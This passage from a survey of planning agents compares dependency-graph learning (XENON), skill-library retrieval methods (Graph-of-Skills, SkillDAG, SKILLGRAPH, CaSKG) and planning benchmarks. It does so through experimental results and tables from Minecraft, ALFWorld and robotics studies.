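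The rules are less reliable when the controller can fail at the right action. In the main experiments, crafting and smelting always worked if the agent had what it needed, but mining could fail for other reasons. If mining is the right action but works only half the time, XENON has a 25% chance of ruling it out before its first success. If mining fails 5% of the time, the chance is 0.25%. A 5% failure rate is realistic for some robots. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) reports about that rate of failures from perception errors when a robot arm handled objects such as sponges. Wrongly ruling out an action loses a correct entry and may send the agent after materials it doesn't need, but the error isn't permanent because XENON resets the counts when it revises the graph.

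### How accurate the graphs became

Lee and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of the 67 items whose requirements, including quantities, exactly matched the game's. They ran each agent for 400 episodes in two versions of Minecraft. In MineRL, the controller was STEVE-1, a trained model that turns short written instructions into key presses and mouse movements. In Mineflayer, the controller was a set of hand-written programs that gather materials much more reliably. All the agents in the table started each episode with nothing, so the results for DECKARD and ADAM come from adapted versions.

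| Agent | MineRL | Mineflayer |
|---|---|---|
| XENON | about 0.6 | about 0.9 |
| Language model asked to correct itself | about 0.4 | about 0.4 |
| DECKARD | about 0.4 | about 0.4 |
| ADAM | about 0.1 | about 0.6 |

Asking the language model to correct its own guesses worked no better than DECKARD's approach of leaving them unchanged until the agent succeeded. This was also true for the 51 items that the agents couldn't have obtained with the initial graph. In MineRL, XENON learned the correct requirements for 51% of these items, and the other two agents learned them for 25% each. XENON also seems to have learned the requirements for about a third of the 12 items that depended on an invented ingredient, while the others learned none.

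Self-correction works better in simpler settings. In a text game about cooking, where each step has only one requirement to learn, such as the right tool, the self-correcting model completed 75% of episodes. DECKARD completed 9%, and XENON, which counts failures instead of relying on the model to correct itself, completed 100%.

### Changing the rules of the game

A test with altered rules shows whether an agent can learn something that contradicts its training. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) uses 20 new games, some of which have hidden rules that conflict with common game knowledge. Lee and colleagues replaced ingredients and actions in a text version of Minecraft, so that an agent might have to smelt an item that players normally craft. They also swapped out parts of XENON to see which mattered. The table shows the accuracy of the dependency graphs after 3,000 steps.

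| Who corrects requirements | Who corrects actions | Normal rules | Altered requirements | Altered actions | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XENON's rules | XENON's rules | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| XENON's rules | Language model | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Language model | XENON's rules | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Nobody | XENON's rules | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

Under normal rules, the language model corrected actions almost as well as XENON's counts did. When the right action contradicted what it had learned in training, accuracy fell to 0.12. It did a little better with altered requirements, where its corrections raised accuracy from 0.13 to 0.30. The model therefore seems to succeed under normal rules largely by remembering how Minecraft works rather than by learning from the failures in its prompt.

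XENON scored 0.97 under favourable conditions, because the text game has a perfect controller. When an action fails there, the cause must be a wrong action or a wrong graph, never a controller error. The drop from 0.97 to about 0.6 in MineRL gives a rough idea of how much an unreliable controller can interfere with learning, although the two environments also differ in other ways.

Lee and colleagues also changed the rules halfway through a run. XENON relearned all seven of the affected items, whether the change was to requirements, actions or both. The self-correcting model relearned 80% of them when only the requirements changed and none when the actions did. However, the researchers told every agent which items had changed, whereas an agent in a real kitchen would have to notice this itself. For strong models, noticing what they don't know may be harder than learning it. *Can Current Agents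 Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) tests whether agents can discover rules in Minecraft and apply them, and the best models succeed on only 26% of its tasks. It finds that frontier models are increasingly held back by failing to identify what they don't know.

### From a correct graph to a finished task

The experiments also show how much a correct graph helps an agent finish tasks. Lee and colleagues set the 67 items as goals in MineRL and ran XENON with either its learned graph or the true one. They compared it with Optimus-1 (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), an agent built around a graph of crafting rules. The table shows success rates for some of the seven groups of items, and the overall figure is the average across all seven.

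| Agent | Language model | Graph | Overall | Wood | Iron | Diamond | Redstone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimus-1 | GPT-4V | True | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Optimus-1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | True | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| XENON | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | True | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| XENON | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Learned | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

When both agents had the true graph and the same 7B model, XENON succeeded more than twice as often as Optimus-1, so a correct graph isn't enough. Optimus-1 puts the relevant part of the graph in the prompt, and the language model writes the whole plan at once. In XENON, a program works out the list of items and quantities, and the model chooses only how to obtain each item. Once an action has worked for an item, XENON doesn't consult the model about it again.

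The 7B model often failed to follow the graph when it wrote whole plans. In 44% of Optimus-1's failed episodes, a plan left out a required item even though it was in the prompt, and in 37% a plan included a wrong action, such as crafting something the agent should have mined. For XENON with the true graph, the figures were 0% and 2%. Some episodes may have had both faults, so between 44% and 81% of Optimus-1's failed episodes had at least one. The other failures presumably came from the controller or other problems.

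This seems to conflict with the goal-graph experiments by Leung and colleagues, in which nearly all plans reached the goal once the prompt included a list of materials. Those experiments used larger models and scored the written plans without running them. The 7B model may be too weak to copy a long list accurately. If so, a stronger model would gain less from XENON's step-by-step method. The GPT-4V results don't settle this, because they come from an earlier paper and Lee and colleagues didn't run XENON with GPT-4V.

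The researchers also made ore much easier to find, to test planning separately from gathering. In standard MineRL, XENON's success rate on iron items with the true graph fell from 83% to 24%. Even a planner that always produced the correct plan reached only 27% with the same controller, and both failed every diamond and gold task.

### Items the agent couldn't learn

XENON's overall success rate fell from 0.79 with the true graph to 0.54 with the learned one, and the loss was concentrated in particular items. In the iron group, the agent with the learned graph succeeded between 76% and 94% of the time on nine items and never on the other seven, which included the bucket, the shears and the hopper. With the true graph, it succeeded at least 78% of the time on each of those seven. We would expect this if a few wrong entries ruined every plan that used them.

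Revision failed most clearly on redstone items, such as the compass and the piston. XENON made them 75% of the time with the true graph and never with the learned one. The language model's guesses for these items were entirely wrong, and XENON couldn't correct them. It builds new entries only from ingredients in recipes it has already encountered, and none of those recipes included redstone.

The last resort was to gather eight of every known material and try again. An agent might pick up some redstone while doing this, but STEVE-1 couldn't gather eight of each material in one episode. The more capable controller in Mineflayer could, and XENON learned five of the six redstone items there. XENON learned all six in every run of the text game, which has a perfect controller. A weak controller therefore makes tasks harder to complete and also prevents the agent from collecting the evidence it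 needs to correct its graph.

### The cost of learning by failing

XENON's rule for deciding that the graph is wrong slows learning when there are many possible actions. An agent that never succeeds needs at least six failures before each revision with three actions, and at least 90 with 45. Lee and colleagues found that, in the text game, learning took about 1,400 steps with three actions and about 10,000 with 45. Raising the number of goal items from 67 to 120 increased the time only to about 2,600 steps. They suggest revising the graph after a fixed number of failures, whichever actions the agent has tried. This would be faster, but the agent would more often revise the graph when the actual mistake was in the action.

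Failures do little harm in a text game, but a robot can break a glass or spill hot oil. One way to reduce the number of failures an agent needs is to have it learn general rules instead of learning about each item separately. *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026) describes a system for a simplified crafting game, in which a language model reads records of successful and failed actions along with the inventory at the time. It proposes rules about when actions fail, checks them against all the records, and fixes any that conflict. The rules have to be simple enough for a program to apply. A rule such as "crafting fails if an ingredient is missing" covers every recipe, so the agent doesn't have to rediscover it for each item. But the system gets the recipes as input, so it doesn't solve the problem XENON addresses.

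Robots may also have to correct the way they recognise conditions, such as whether a part is in place. *Recover, Discover, Plan* (2026) describes a robot system that starts with a few conditions and learns new ones from its failures. When the researchers added errors to the initial conditions, the system still planned well because it discarded the unreliable ones and learned replacements. On a real robot, most of the remaining failures happened during insertion, when small perception errors left objects misaligned.

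XENON wouldn't revise its graph after a latent failure, such as the contaminated food in the kitchen study, because it would count the step that caused the failure as a success.

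## Skill libraries and the links between skills

XENON records what a successful recipe used up. An agent can also store the whole procedure in a skill library and retrieve it when a task needs it. The library holds skills, such as cooling food in a fridge, while a dependency graph records what the agent must do before each one, such as picking the food up. Plan4MC has both, since each node in its graph is a skill, and it trained controllers for many of them.

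Many skill libraries have no graph, so the language model has to work out which other skills a retrieved skill relies on. Leaving out needed steps was the models' most common mistake in the household tests described earlier. Several systems from 2026 add links between stored skills to help with this.

### Storing and finding a skill

The best-known early example is Voyager, a Minecraft agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023. GPT-4 writes short programs that call the game's basic actions, and the agent stores the ones that work so it can reuse them in later tasks. *ODYSSEY* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds on Voyager's software and has a larger library, with 40 basic skills and 183 that combine them.

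Odyssey makes its skills searchable by having a language model write a description of each one from its code. A smaller model turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When the planner sets a subgoal, the system embeds it too and finds the five skills with the closest descriptions. The language model picks one of the five, and the agent runs that skill's code.

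Odyssey's programs also handle their own prerequisites. The program for mining a diamond checks whether the agent has an iron pickaxe. If it doesn't, the program calls the one for crafting an iron pickaxe, which handles its own prerequisites in the same way. The dependency graph is therefore in the library's code, and the language model doesn't have to plan the chain. In 120 attempts, the agent got a diamond within five minutes 22% of the time, within ten minutes 93% of the time, and within 15 minutes every time. These programs control the character directly, so the figures aren't comparable with those for agents whose learned controllers often fail.

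The planner still matters when no single stored program covers the goal. In one test, the agent had to decide which weapons and armor to craft before fighting a zombie, a spider or a skeleton. With LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, as the planner, it succeeded in four of eight attempts against each monster. With the same skill library and a version of the model trained on questions and answers from the Minecraft Wiki, it succeeded in all eight attempts against each.

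### How a library can preserve a mistake

A library like Voyager's stores skills that worked, but a single success doesn't show why a skill worked. In *Mars*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of memory in altered versions of Crafter. They changed the terrain, the survival rules, or the dependencies between tasks. For example, mining stone might yield wood. They wrote a simplified skill-library agent based on Voyager and JARVIS-1, another Minecraft agent, and gave it five episodes to learn each world. The agent stored plans that succeeded and discarded those that failed.

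Suppose this agent plans to get wood from a tree, mines a stone in its way, and ends up with wood. Because the agent reached its goal, the library stores the plan, which names the tree. The next time the agent needs wood, it retrieves that plan and walks to a tree, which may yield something else. Nothing in the library distinguishes this plan from one that succeeded for the right reason.

The table shows average rewards for agents that used GPT-4. An agent earns one point for each new achievement and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes by one. ReAct has no skill library. The agents in the last column have a store of rules as well as a skill library.

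| What differs from normal Crafter | ReAct | Skill library | Library and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Terrain | 7.4 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Survival | 6.4 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Dependencies | 5.0 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| Terrain and survival | 6.7 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| Terrain and dependencies | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Survival and dependencies | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| All three | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

The library agent did much worse than ReAct when only the dependencies changed. Tang and colleagues suggest that an agent that stores only successes can't easily identify what made them work, and so forms wrong plans. They also note that the library agent plans several steps ahead, while ReAct adapts after each step. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and results from the other worlds don't fit the first well. The library agent did slightly better than ReAct in two other worlds with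 altered dependencies, and much worse in one with normal dependencies. A library can do harm in an unfamiliar world, but it is uncertain how much of that harm comes from stored mistakes.

For the last column, the researchers had the model reflect after every subgoal, whether it succeeded or failed, and write down rules that might explain the result. This raised the reward in the world with altered dependencies from 1.5 to 5.6. Rules such as "mining stone yields wood" resemble entries in a dependency graph, and failures count as evidence for them. The agent still found only about 28% of the true rules.

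### Prerequisites that don't resemble the request

Even if every stored skill is correct, a search by similarity can miss one that the task needs. *SkillDAG* (Bai, Wan et al., 2026) gives the example of a skill for cooling an object and a skill for picking one up. Their descriptions have little in common, but the robot must pick up an apple before cooling it. A request for a cooled apple on the countertop mentions cooling and placing but not finding the apple or picking it up, so the skills for those steps may rank below irrelevant ones that mention apples or counters.

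Omitting a skill matters only if it contains information the model doesn't already have. *Graph-of-Skills* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared retrieving skills by similarity with giving the model the whole library, using ALFWorld and SkillsBench, a set of 87 technical tasks such as analysing earthquake recordings. With all three models tested, retrieval by similarity did worse than the whole library on SkillsBench but better in ALFWorld. Without the relevant skill, most models will probably still have a robot pick up an apple before cooling it, but they are less likely to convert a particular data file before using it.

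### Walking dependencies backwards

Graph-of-Skills starts with the skills that match the request and follows links from them to add prerequisites. It builds the links before any task begins. A program records the inputs and outputs of each skill, and a language model fills in gaps in the documentation. If the outputs of one skill overlap enough with the inputs of another, the program adds a dependency link from the first to the second. A language model then looks at up to eight likely partners for each skill and can add more links, including between skills that are often used in sequence or can replace each other.

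When a request arrives, the system picks about five skills that match it in wording or meaning and gives each a share of the starting score. It then spreads the score along the links with personalised PageRank, a variant of the method Google first used to rank web pages:

s_new = αp + (1 − α)Tᵀs

The vector s lists the current scores, p lists the starting shares, and T records how each skill's score is divided among its neighbours. In each round, a weight of α = 0.2 goes back to the starting skills, and the rounds repeat until the scores settle. Scores spread along dependency links in both directions, so they can reach a skill's prerequisites as well as the skills that use its results. The system then adjusts the ranking for direct matches with the request and gives the agent up to eight skills.

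Take the request for a cooled apple on the countertop, and suppose the library has four relevant skills linked in a chain, from finding an object to picking it up, cooling it and placing it. The request matches only the last two, which start with half the score each. Solving the equation for this chain, before any adjustment for direct matches, gives these scores:

| Skill | Start | Forwards only | Both directions |
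|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Pick up an object | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Cool an object | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Place an object | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

Following the links only forwards passes score from cooling to placing, but not to the two missing skills. In a larger library, it would also pass score to skills that use a placed object, such as setting a table, and these could take up the limited space in the prompt.

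Liu and colleagues tested how the direction in which scores spread along skill links affects performance on SkillsBench, using GPT-5.2 Codex and a library of 1,000 skills. The full system scored 34.4. The score fell to 29.3 without any spreading and to 25.3 with forward spreading only, so following the links the wrong way was worse than not following them at all. In a separate retrieval test, the system found both skills in a dependency link 65% of the time when it could follow links backwards, 48% of the time without the graph, and 36% of the time when it could only follow links forwards.

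Those results come from technical tasks, and the gains in ALFWorld were smaller. Each figure below is the success rate over 140 episodes, averaged over two runs.

| Model | Whole library | Similarity | Graph-of-Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.3% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 47.1% | 50.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 89.3% | 92.9% | 93.6% |

The largest gain over retrieval by similarity alone is 4.3 percentage points, or about six episodes. The researchers suggest that the gains are small partly because the ALFWorld skills have no consistent lists of inputs and outputs. Retrieval also cut Claude's token use from 1.5 million per episode to about 27,000, but similarity alone cut it by nearly as much.

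The graph is sparse and hard to reproduce. In the 200-skill version, 59 skills had no links at all. An audit of 40 links found that all were valid but six had the wrong type. When the researchers rebuilt the graph from the same documents, the builds shared only about 30% of their combined links. The links in any one graph are mostly sensible, but each build misses many other sensible links, and the missing links differ between builds.

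### Letting the agent search and edit the graph

Graph-of-Skills gives the agent a finished selection of skills, whereas SkillDAG lets the agent search the graph at any point and choose which skills to load. Each search returns the five closest matches, the skills linked to them within two steps, and any skills known to conflict with them. The links are labelled, so the agent can distinguish a prerequisite, such as picking up an object before cooling it, from an alternative.

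To find links that similarity would miss, SkillDAG gives most skills two embeddings. One represents what the skill does. For the other, a language model generates a few tasks that would use the skill and summarises what they need beforehand. The cooling skill, for example, needs an object in the hand, which is close to what the pickup skill provides. A language model then decides whether to link each candidate pair.

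The agent can add, remove or relabel links between skills as it works. Before making an edit, it requests a preview, which includes the existing links between the two skills and the history of earlier edits. The system rejects any edit that would create a loop of prerequisites or mark two skills as both conflicting and useful together. It also keeps a log so that someone can undo an edit. But a single episode is enough evidence for a new link, so the agent can still record a coincidence as a dependency.

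With MiniMax-M2.7, SkillDAG completed 94 of 140 ALFWorld episodes and Graph-of-Skills completed 74, a difference of 14.3 percentage points. With GPT-5.2 Codex, both completed 93.6% of the episodes. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SkillDAG completed 116 episodes and Graph-of-Skills completed 105.

The graph accounts for only a small part of the 14.3 points. Bai and colleagues also ran versions of SkillDAG with some of its features removed:

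| System, with MiniMax-M2.7 | Episodes completed |
|---|---|
| Graph-of-Skills | 74 |
| SkillDAG, similarity search only | 87 |
| SkillDAG with links but no editing | 89 |
| SkillDAG with links and editing | 94 |

An agent that could search by similarity whenever it chose succeeded in 13 more episodes than Graph-of-Skills. Adding the links gained two more episodes and editing them gained five, but differences this small could easily be chance. The main benefit seems to come from letting the agent decide when and what to search for, although the two systems also had different retrieval instructions. SkillDAG used about 2.4 times as many input tokens as Graph-of-Skills, mostly because the model's requests were longer.

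### Learning the links from success

A language model's guesses about links can be wrong, so other researchers have tried to improve them with evidence. In *SKILLGRAPH*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B by trial and error while updating its skill library. The skills are short pieces of advice that OpenAI's o3 model extracted from successful and failed episodes. One kind of link marks a skill as a prerequisite for another. A second connects general advice to a particular skill it helps with, and a third connects skills that often appear together in successful episodes.

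Before each task, the system selects skills suited to the task type and follows links backwards to their prerequisites and forwards to related skills. It sorts up to eight of these skills so that prerequisites come first, and puts the list in the prompt. After successful episodes, it adds 0.05 to the weight of each link used, up to a maximum of 1. At each checkpoint, it multiplies all weights by 0.99 and removes links whose weight falls below 0.05.

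These settings remove bad links very slowly. A link that starts at 0.3 and never helps would need about 180 checkpoints to reach 0.05, but a 200-step training run with a checkpoint every five steps has only 40. A useless link also gains weight whenever it happens to be used in a successful episode, so the graph can represent association as dependence, as a library of successful plans can.

The graph starts with no prerequisite links. The paper describes in detail only one way to create them, which is to have o3 split a broad skill into smaller ones and order them. Success and failure determine which skills o3 splits, but o3 orders the smaller ones by its own judgement.

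The trained agent succeeded in 93.1% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.6% for the same training method without skills. It reached 89.9% with an unlinked library, 87.5% with only the prerequisite links removed, and 59.4% when it retrieved skills without following or sorting the links.

The full graph scored about three points higher than the unlinked library, which is a fairer measure of the value of order than the 34-point difference in the last figure. The unlinked library has no order either, yet it scored 30 points higher than the version behind that figure. Something else must have gone wrong in that version, perhaps because the rest of the system depended on the step the researchers had removed.

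### Testing the links before using them

*CaSKG* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to test proposed links between skills before any task begins. For a link from picking up to cooling, the model predicts what would happen if the pickup skill were unavailable, if an unrelated skill replaced it, and if the order were reversed. It scores each test from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning stronger evidence for the link.

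A score e counts for the link if it is above 0.5 and otherwise against it, with a weight of 2|e − 0.5|, or a small minimum if e is close to 0.5. If F is the total weight in favour and A the total against, the confidence in the link is

c = (1 + F) / (2 + F + A)

Suppose the three scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The weights are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, all in favour of the link, and the confidence is 2.8/3.8, or 0.74. If the last score were 0.3, its weight would count against the link and the confidence would fall to 0.63. Three perfect scores give a confidence of only 0.8. The system keeps links with high confidence at full strength, weakens uncertain ones and removes those with low confidence.

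The model predicts the test results from the two skills' descriptions, without an agent carrying out the tests, so an error that produced a wrong link could also lead the model to confirm it. With 1,000 skills, CaSKG found 9,937 possible links, tested 500 and published 3,292, so at least 2,792 of the published links (about 85%) were untested. CaSKG gives untested links a low weight.

The researchers compared CaSKG with three other methods on the same 140 ALFWorld tasks, using six models from 2026.

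| Model | Whole library | Similarity | Graph-of-Skills | CaSKG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 42.9% | 45.7% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.9% | 78.6% | 77.9% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 72.9% | 55.0% | 60.7% | 75.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.9% | 90.0% | 93.6% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.3% | 78.6% | 88.6% | 92.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 97.9% |

CaSKG did best with every model, but the tests account for little of its lead. When Li and colleagues skipped the tests and published all 9,937 links, MiniMax succeeded 71.4% of the time instead of 73.6%, a difference of three episodes. That is still well above the 63.6% it achieved with Graph-of-Skills. Most of the gain must come from other parts of CaSKG, such as the wider range of evidence it uses to propose links.

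Retrieval can lower a model's success rate. With GPT-5.6-Luna, similarity search lowered it by 18 points compared with providing the whole library, and Graph-of-Skills lowered it by 12. A poor selection can leave out useful skills and fill the prompt with distracting ones, so a model may do better choosing from the whole library itself.

Scores from different studies aren't directly comparable, even for the same system. Graph-of-Skills with MiniMax M2.7 succeeded in 54.3% of ALFWorld episodes in the original study, 52.9% in the SkillDAG study and 63.6% in the CaSKG study. That spread is about as large as CaSKG's lead over Graph-of-Skills with this model.

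### What the agent does with the skills

These graphs help give the model the right skills, but none of them forces the agent to use those skills in a valid order. In the cooled-apple example, Graph-of-Skills ranks cooling first and finding last because it ranks skills by relevance. SKILLGRAPH lists prerequisites first, but only as advice in the prompt.

With MiniMax, SkillDAG failed in 46 episodes. In 32 of them, the agent got stuck in a loop, trying actions that had no effect. Most often, it tried to use an object in another room without going there first, then searched the skill library again instead of moving. In five other failed episodes, it put the object in place without completing the required change, such as cooling it. The agent missed these steps even though it could look up instructions for them at any time.

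In one episode from the CaSKG study, GLM-5.2 had similar problems when it had to cool an apple and put it on a countertop within 30 steps. With the whole skill library, it cooled the apple but never placed it. Similarity search returned mostly unrelated skills about simulation and parallel computing. With Graph-of-Skills, the agent found the apple late, cooled it and ran out of steps. With CaSKG, it finished in 27 steps. The researchers chose this episode to illustrate their method, but GLM-5.2 succeeded at least 95% of the time with every method.

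There is less direct evidence on how often agents reuse stored skills. Liu and colleagues examined ten technical tasks in detail. The agent with the whole library didn't clearly reuse any of the main skills in three of them, and the agent with similarity search used nothing helpful from the library in six. With Graph-of-Skills, the agent used at least one relevant skill in all ten, but that didn't guarantee success. In the earthquake task, the agent with the whole library assembled a complete set of tools and passed, while Graph-of-Skills retrieved only some of them and the agent failed. In another task, an agent retrieved several suitable skills for controlling a car's speed but still scored zero.

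A small library may not need retrieval. On SkillsBench with GPT-5.2 Codex and 200 skills, giving the agent the whole library scored 32.5, and Graph-of-Skills scored 32.1. Graph-of-Skills scored higher only with 500 or more skills. The prompt for a household robot with a few dozen skills could list them all, and its designers would gain more from making sure the agent uses each skill only when its preconditions hold than from adding retrieval.

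In Odyssey, each program checks for what it needs. The precondition checker that Byrd and colleagues tested does this from outside the skill. The studies of linked libraries didn't combine their graphs with such a checker. Most of the skills in these libraries are written as advice for a language model, so someone would first have to state their preconditions in a form that a program can test. Better retrieval would not remove that need.

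## Whether stronger models still need graphs and search

In the CaSKG study, a linked skill library helped MiniMax-M2.7 far more than GLM-5.2, which already completed nearly all its ALFWorld tasks without the links. If models keep improving, outside structure could help them much less.

The argument for doing without graphs and search is that stronger models make fewer planning mistakes, so there are fewer to prevent. On this view, the remaining failures come from perception and movement, which a better plan can't fix. Graphs and search also take time and labour, and they can stop an agent from doing something sensible that the author of the rules didn't foresee.

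### From PlanBench to competition problems

PlanBench is a set of formal planning tasks that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022 to test language models. The tasks include stacking blocks and delivering packages, and some versions disguise the names so that a model can't rely on what the words usually mean. Early models did badly, and for several years researchers cited such results as evidence that language models can't plan.

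Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder tasks. PlanBench's block-stacking problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new set has 360 tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the PDDL files and wrote a plan without tools, and a program checked every plan. The researchers also ran classical planning programs for up to 30 minutes per task. In a second version of the tasks, they replaced every name with a random string.

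| Planner | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

Familiarity with the puzzles explains little of Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. When random names replaced the original ones, it still recognised four of the eight domains, for example by inferring that a grid with pushable objects was Sokoban. In the other four, which it never recognised, it solved 134 tasks, compared with 141 under the original names. Stronger models have come out since, so the best current scores are probably higher.

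These results show that a strong model can do the job of a search program when its prompt contains the complete rules. Every model had those rules, so the results don't show that a model can plan without them. A developer who has the rules can also run a classical planner, which usually needs only seconds on one processor core.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and the classical planner Scorpion Maidu are also stronger in different domains. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making and serving sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On tasks about planetary rovers, Scorpion Maidu solved 31 and Gemini solved 16. The better scores in each domain add up to 279 tasks, so a developer who ran both and checked the plans would solve at least 34 more than with Gemini alone.

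The findings seem to conflict with the July 2026 study of formal planning questions by Huang and colleagues, which found that larger models were hardly better at judging what could ever be reached. One reason may be that the study tested only fairly small open models. Another is that a model can often find a valid plan without exploring the possibilities. In block stacking, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then rebuilt the stacks, which always works. Sokoban has no such shortcut, and Gemini solved only 15 of its 45 tasks, fewer than any of the three classical planners tested alongside it, which solved 17 to 22.

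### PlanBench with recent models

On PlanBench, how much a classical planner helps depends heavily on the language model. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a language model translates a written task into PDDL and a classical planner solves it. If a checking program finds errors, the model revises the PDDL files, for up to four rounds. The table compares this system with the same models writing plans on their own.

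| PlanBench tasks | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Blocks, disguised names | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics, disguised names | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

The planner did not improve Gemini 3 Flash's scores, but it made GPT-5.4's nearly perfect. GPT-5.4's low scores without the planner probably understate its ability, because the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on the same tasks, also without a planner. The settings may have lowered GPT-5.4's scores, for example by limiting how much it reasoned. The scoring method may also have lowered them, because a language model compared each plan with a reference solution and could have rejected valid plans that took a different route.

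A newer model won't necessarily plan well. With the planner, both models scored at least 90% on every set of tasks, so the choice of model and settings mattered much less.

### Tasks that don't state their rules

An agent in a house or a game has to discover many of the objects and rules that a formal task lists in full. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten vision-language models in October 2026. They used 157 planning tasks from simulated households, navigation and science experiments, and 182 manipulation tasks that required control of a robot arm or gripper. Each model attempted each task once. The table shows six of the ten models.

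| Model | Planning | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Astra (OpenAI) | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| Fable (Anthropic) | 63.7% | 24.7% |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 31.2% | 20.9% |
| Qwen-397B | 19.1% | 9.9% |

Manipulation was harder than planning for most of these models, which supports the view that movement is now the main obstacle. But the best planner still failed a fifth of the planning tasks, and Opus 5.5, the best model at manipulation, failed about half of the planning tasks. Only eight of the 157 tasks were solved by all ten models, and seven of those came from a version of VirtualHome that describes the scene in symbols instead of images.

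Because the models acted step by step and saw the results, misreading an image or controlling a simulated body poorly could also lower their planning scores. Some agents completed the early steps but stopped before reaching the goal. Others put an object on the outside of a fixture instead of in its basin. Checking the final state would catch both mistakes, but checking preconditions would not.

Minecraft shows more clearly what happens as prerequisites accumulate. *MINEEXPLORER* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 813 tasks, each with one to four subtasks. The instruction doesn't mention all the subtasks, so an agent may have to realise that it needs a particular tool before it can mine a block. The researchers removed subtasks that depend on knowing Minecraft-specific rules, such as unusual recipes. The table shows how often three models from early 2026 completed the whole task.

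| Subtasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.7% | 74.2% | 40.4% |
| 2 | 32.7% | 28.7% | 10.2% |
| 3 | 20.7% | 15.2% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 8.4% | 2.6% |

If Claude Opus 4.6 had completed each subtask 77.7% of the time regardless of the others, it would have finished 36% of the four-part tasks, three times its actual rate. Its results on the longer tasks fit a success rate of 57% to 59% per subtask. Each subtask therefore seems harder when it is part of a chain, and the lower rate compounds. The step limit probably doesn't explain the lower rate, because Claude's successful attempts at these tasks took an average of 107 of the 1,800 permitted steps.

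It is less clear that a dependency graph would have helped. When people reviewed Claude's failures, the most common cause was navigation, and only about 10% came from pursuing the wrong goal. A graph of recipes would also have been little use, since the researchers had filtered out tasks that depend on recipes. But an agent that doesn't know what to look for may wander in a way that looks like poor navigation.

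More reasoning didn't make up for the missing structure. Qwen3-VL-32B completed 9.5% of all tasks in thinking mode and 10.1% without it. Claude's lead over the other models deserves some caution because Ju and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to create the tasks, then had people judge the tasks' quality by watching the model's attempts at them.

### A direct test with GPT-6 Astra

The most direct evidence against adding structure comes from *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, November 2026). In this study, GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot arm by choosing where the gripper should go next, and conventional software then moved the joints. The researchers varied one part of the surrounding software at a time, ran each version three times on 20 tabletop tasks, and kept whichever version worked best.

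In one comparison, an extra call to the model divided the task into subtasks before the robot moved. The success rate was 61.7% with this step and 65.0% without it. In another, the model analysed earlier failures and condensed them into 12 general reminders, such as to keep track of the objects, their order and the work already done. The success rate was 60.0% with these reminders in the prompt, compared with 65.0% without them.

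These gaps are two and three runs out of 60, well within chance. The study found no sign that planning or reminders help, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Its results for reasoning effort show how noisy such comparisons are. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 58.3% of the time at medium effort, 51.7% at high effort and 65.0% at the highest setting.

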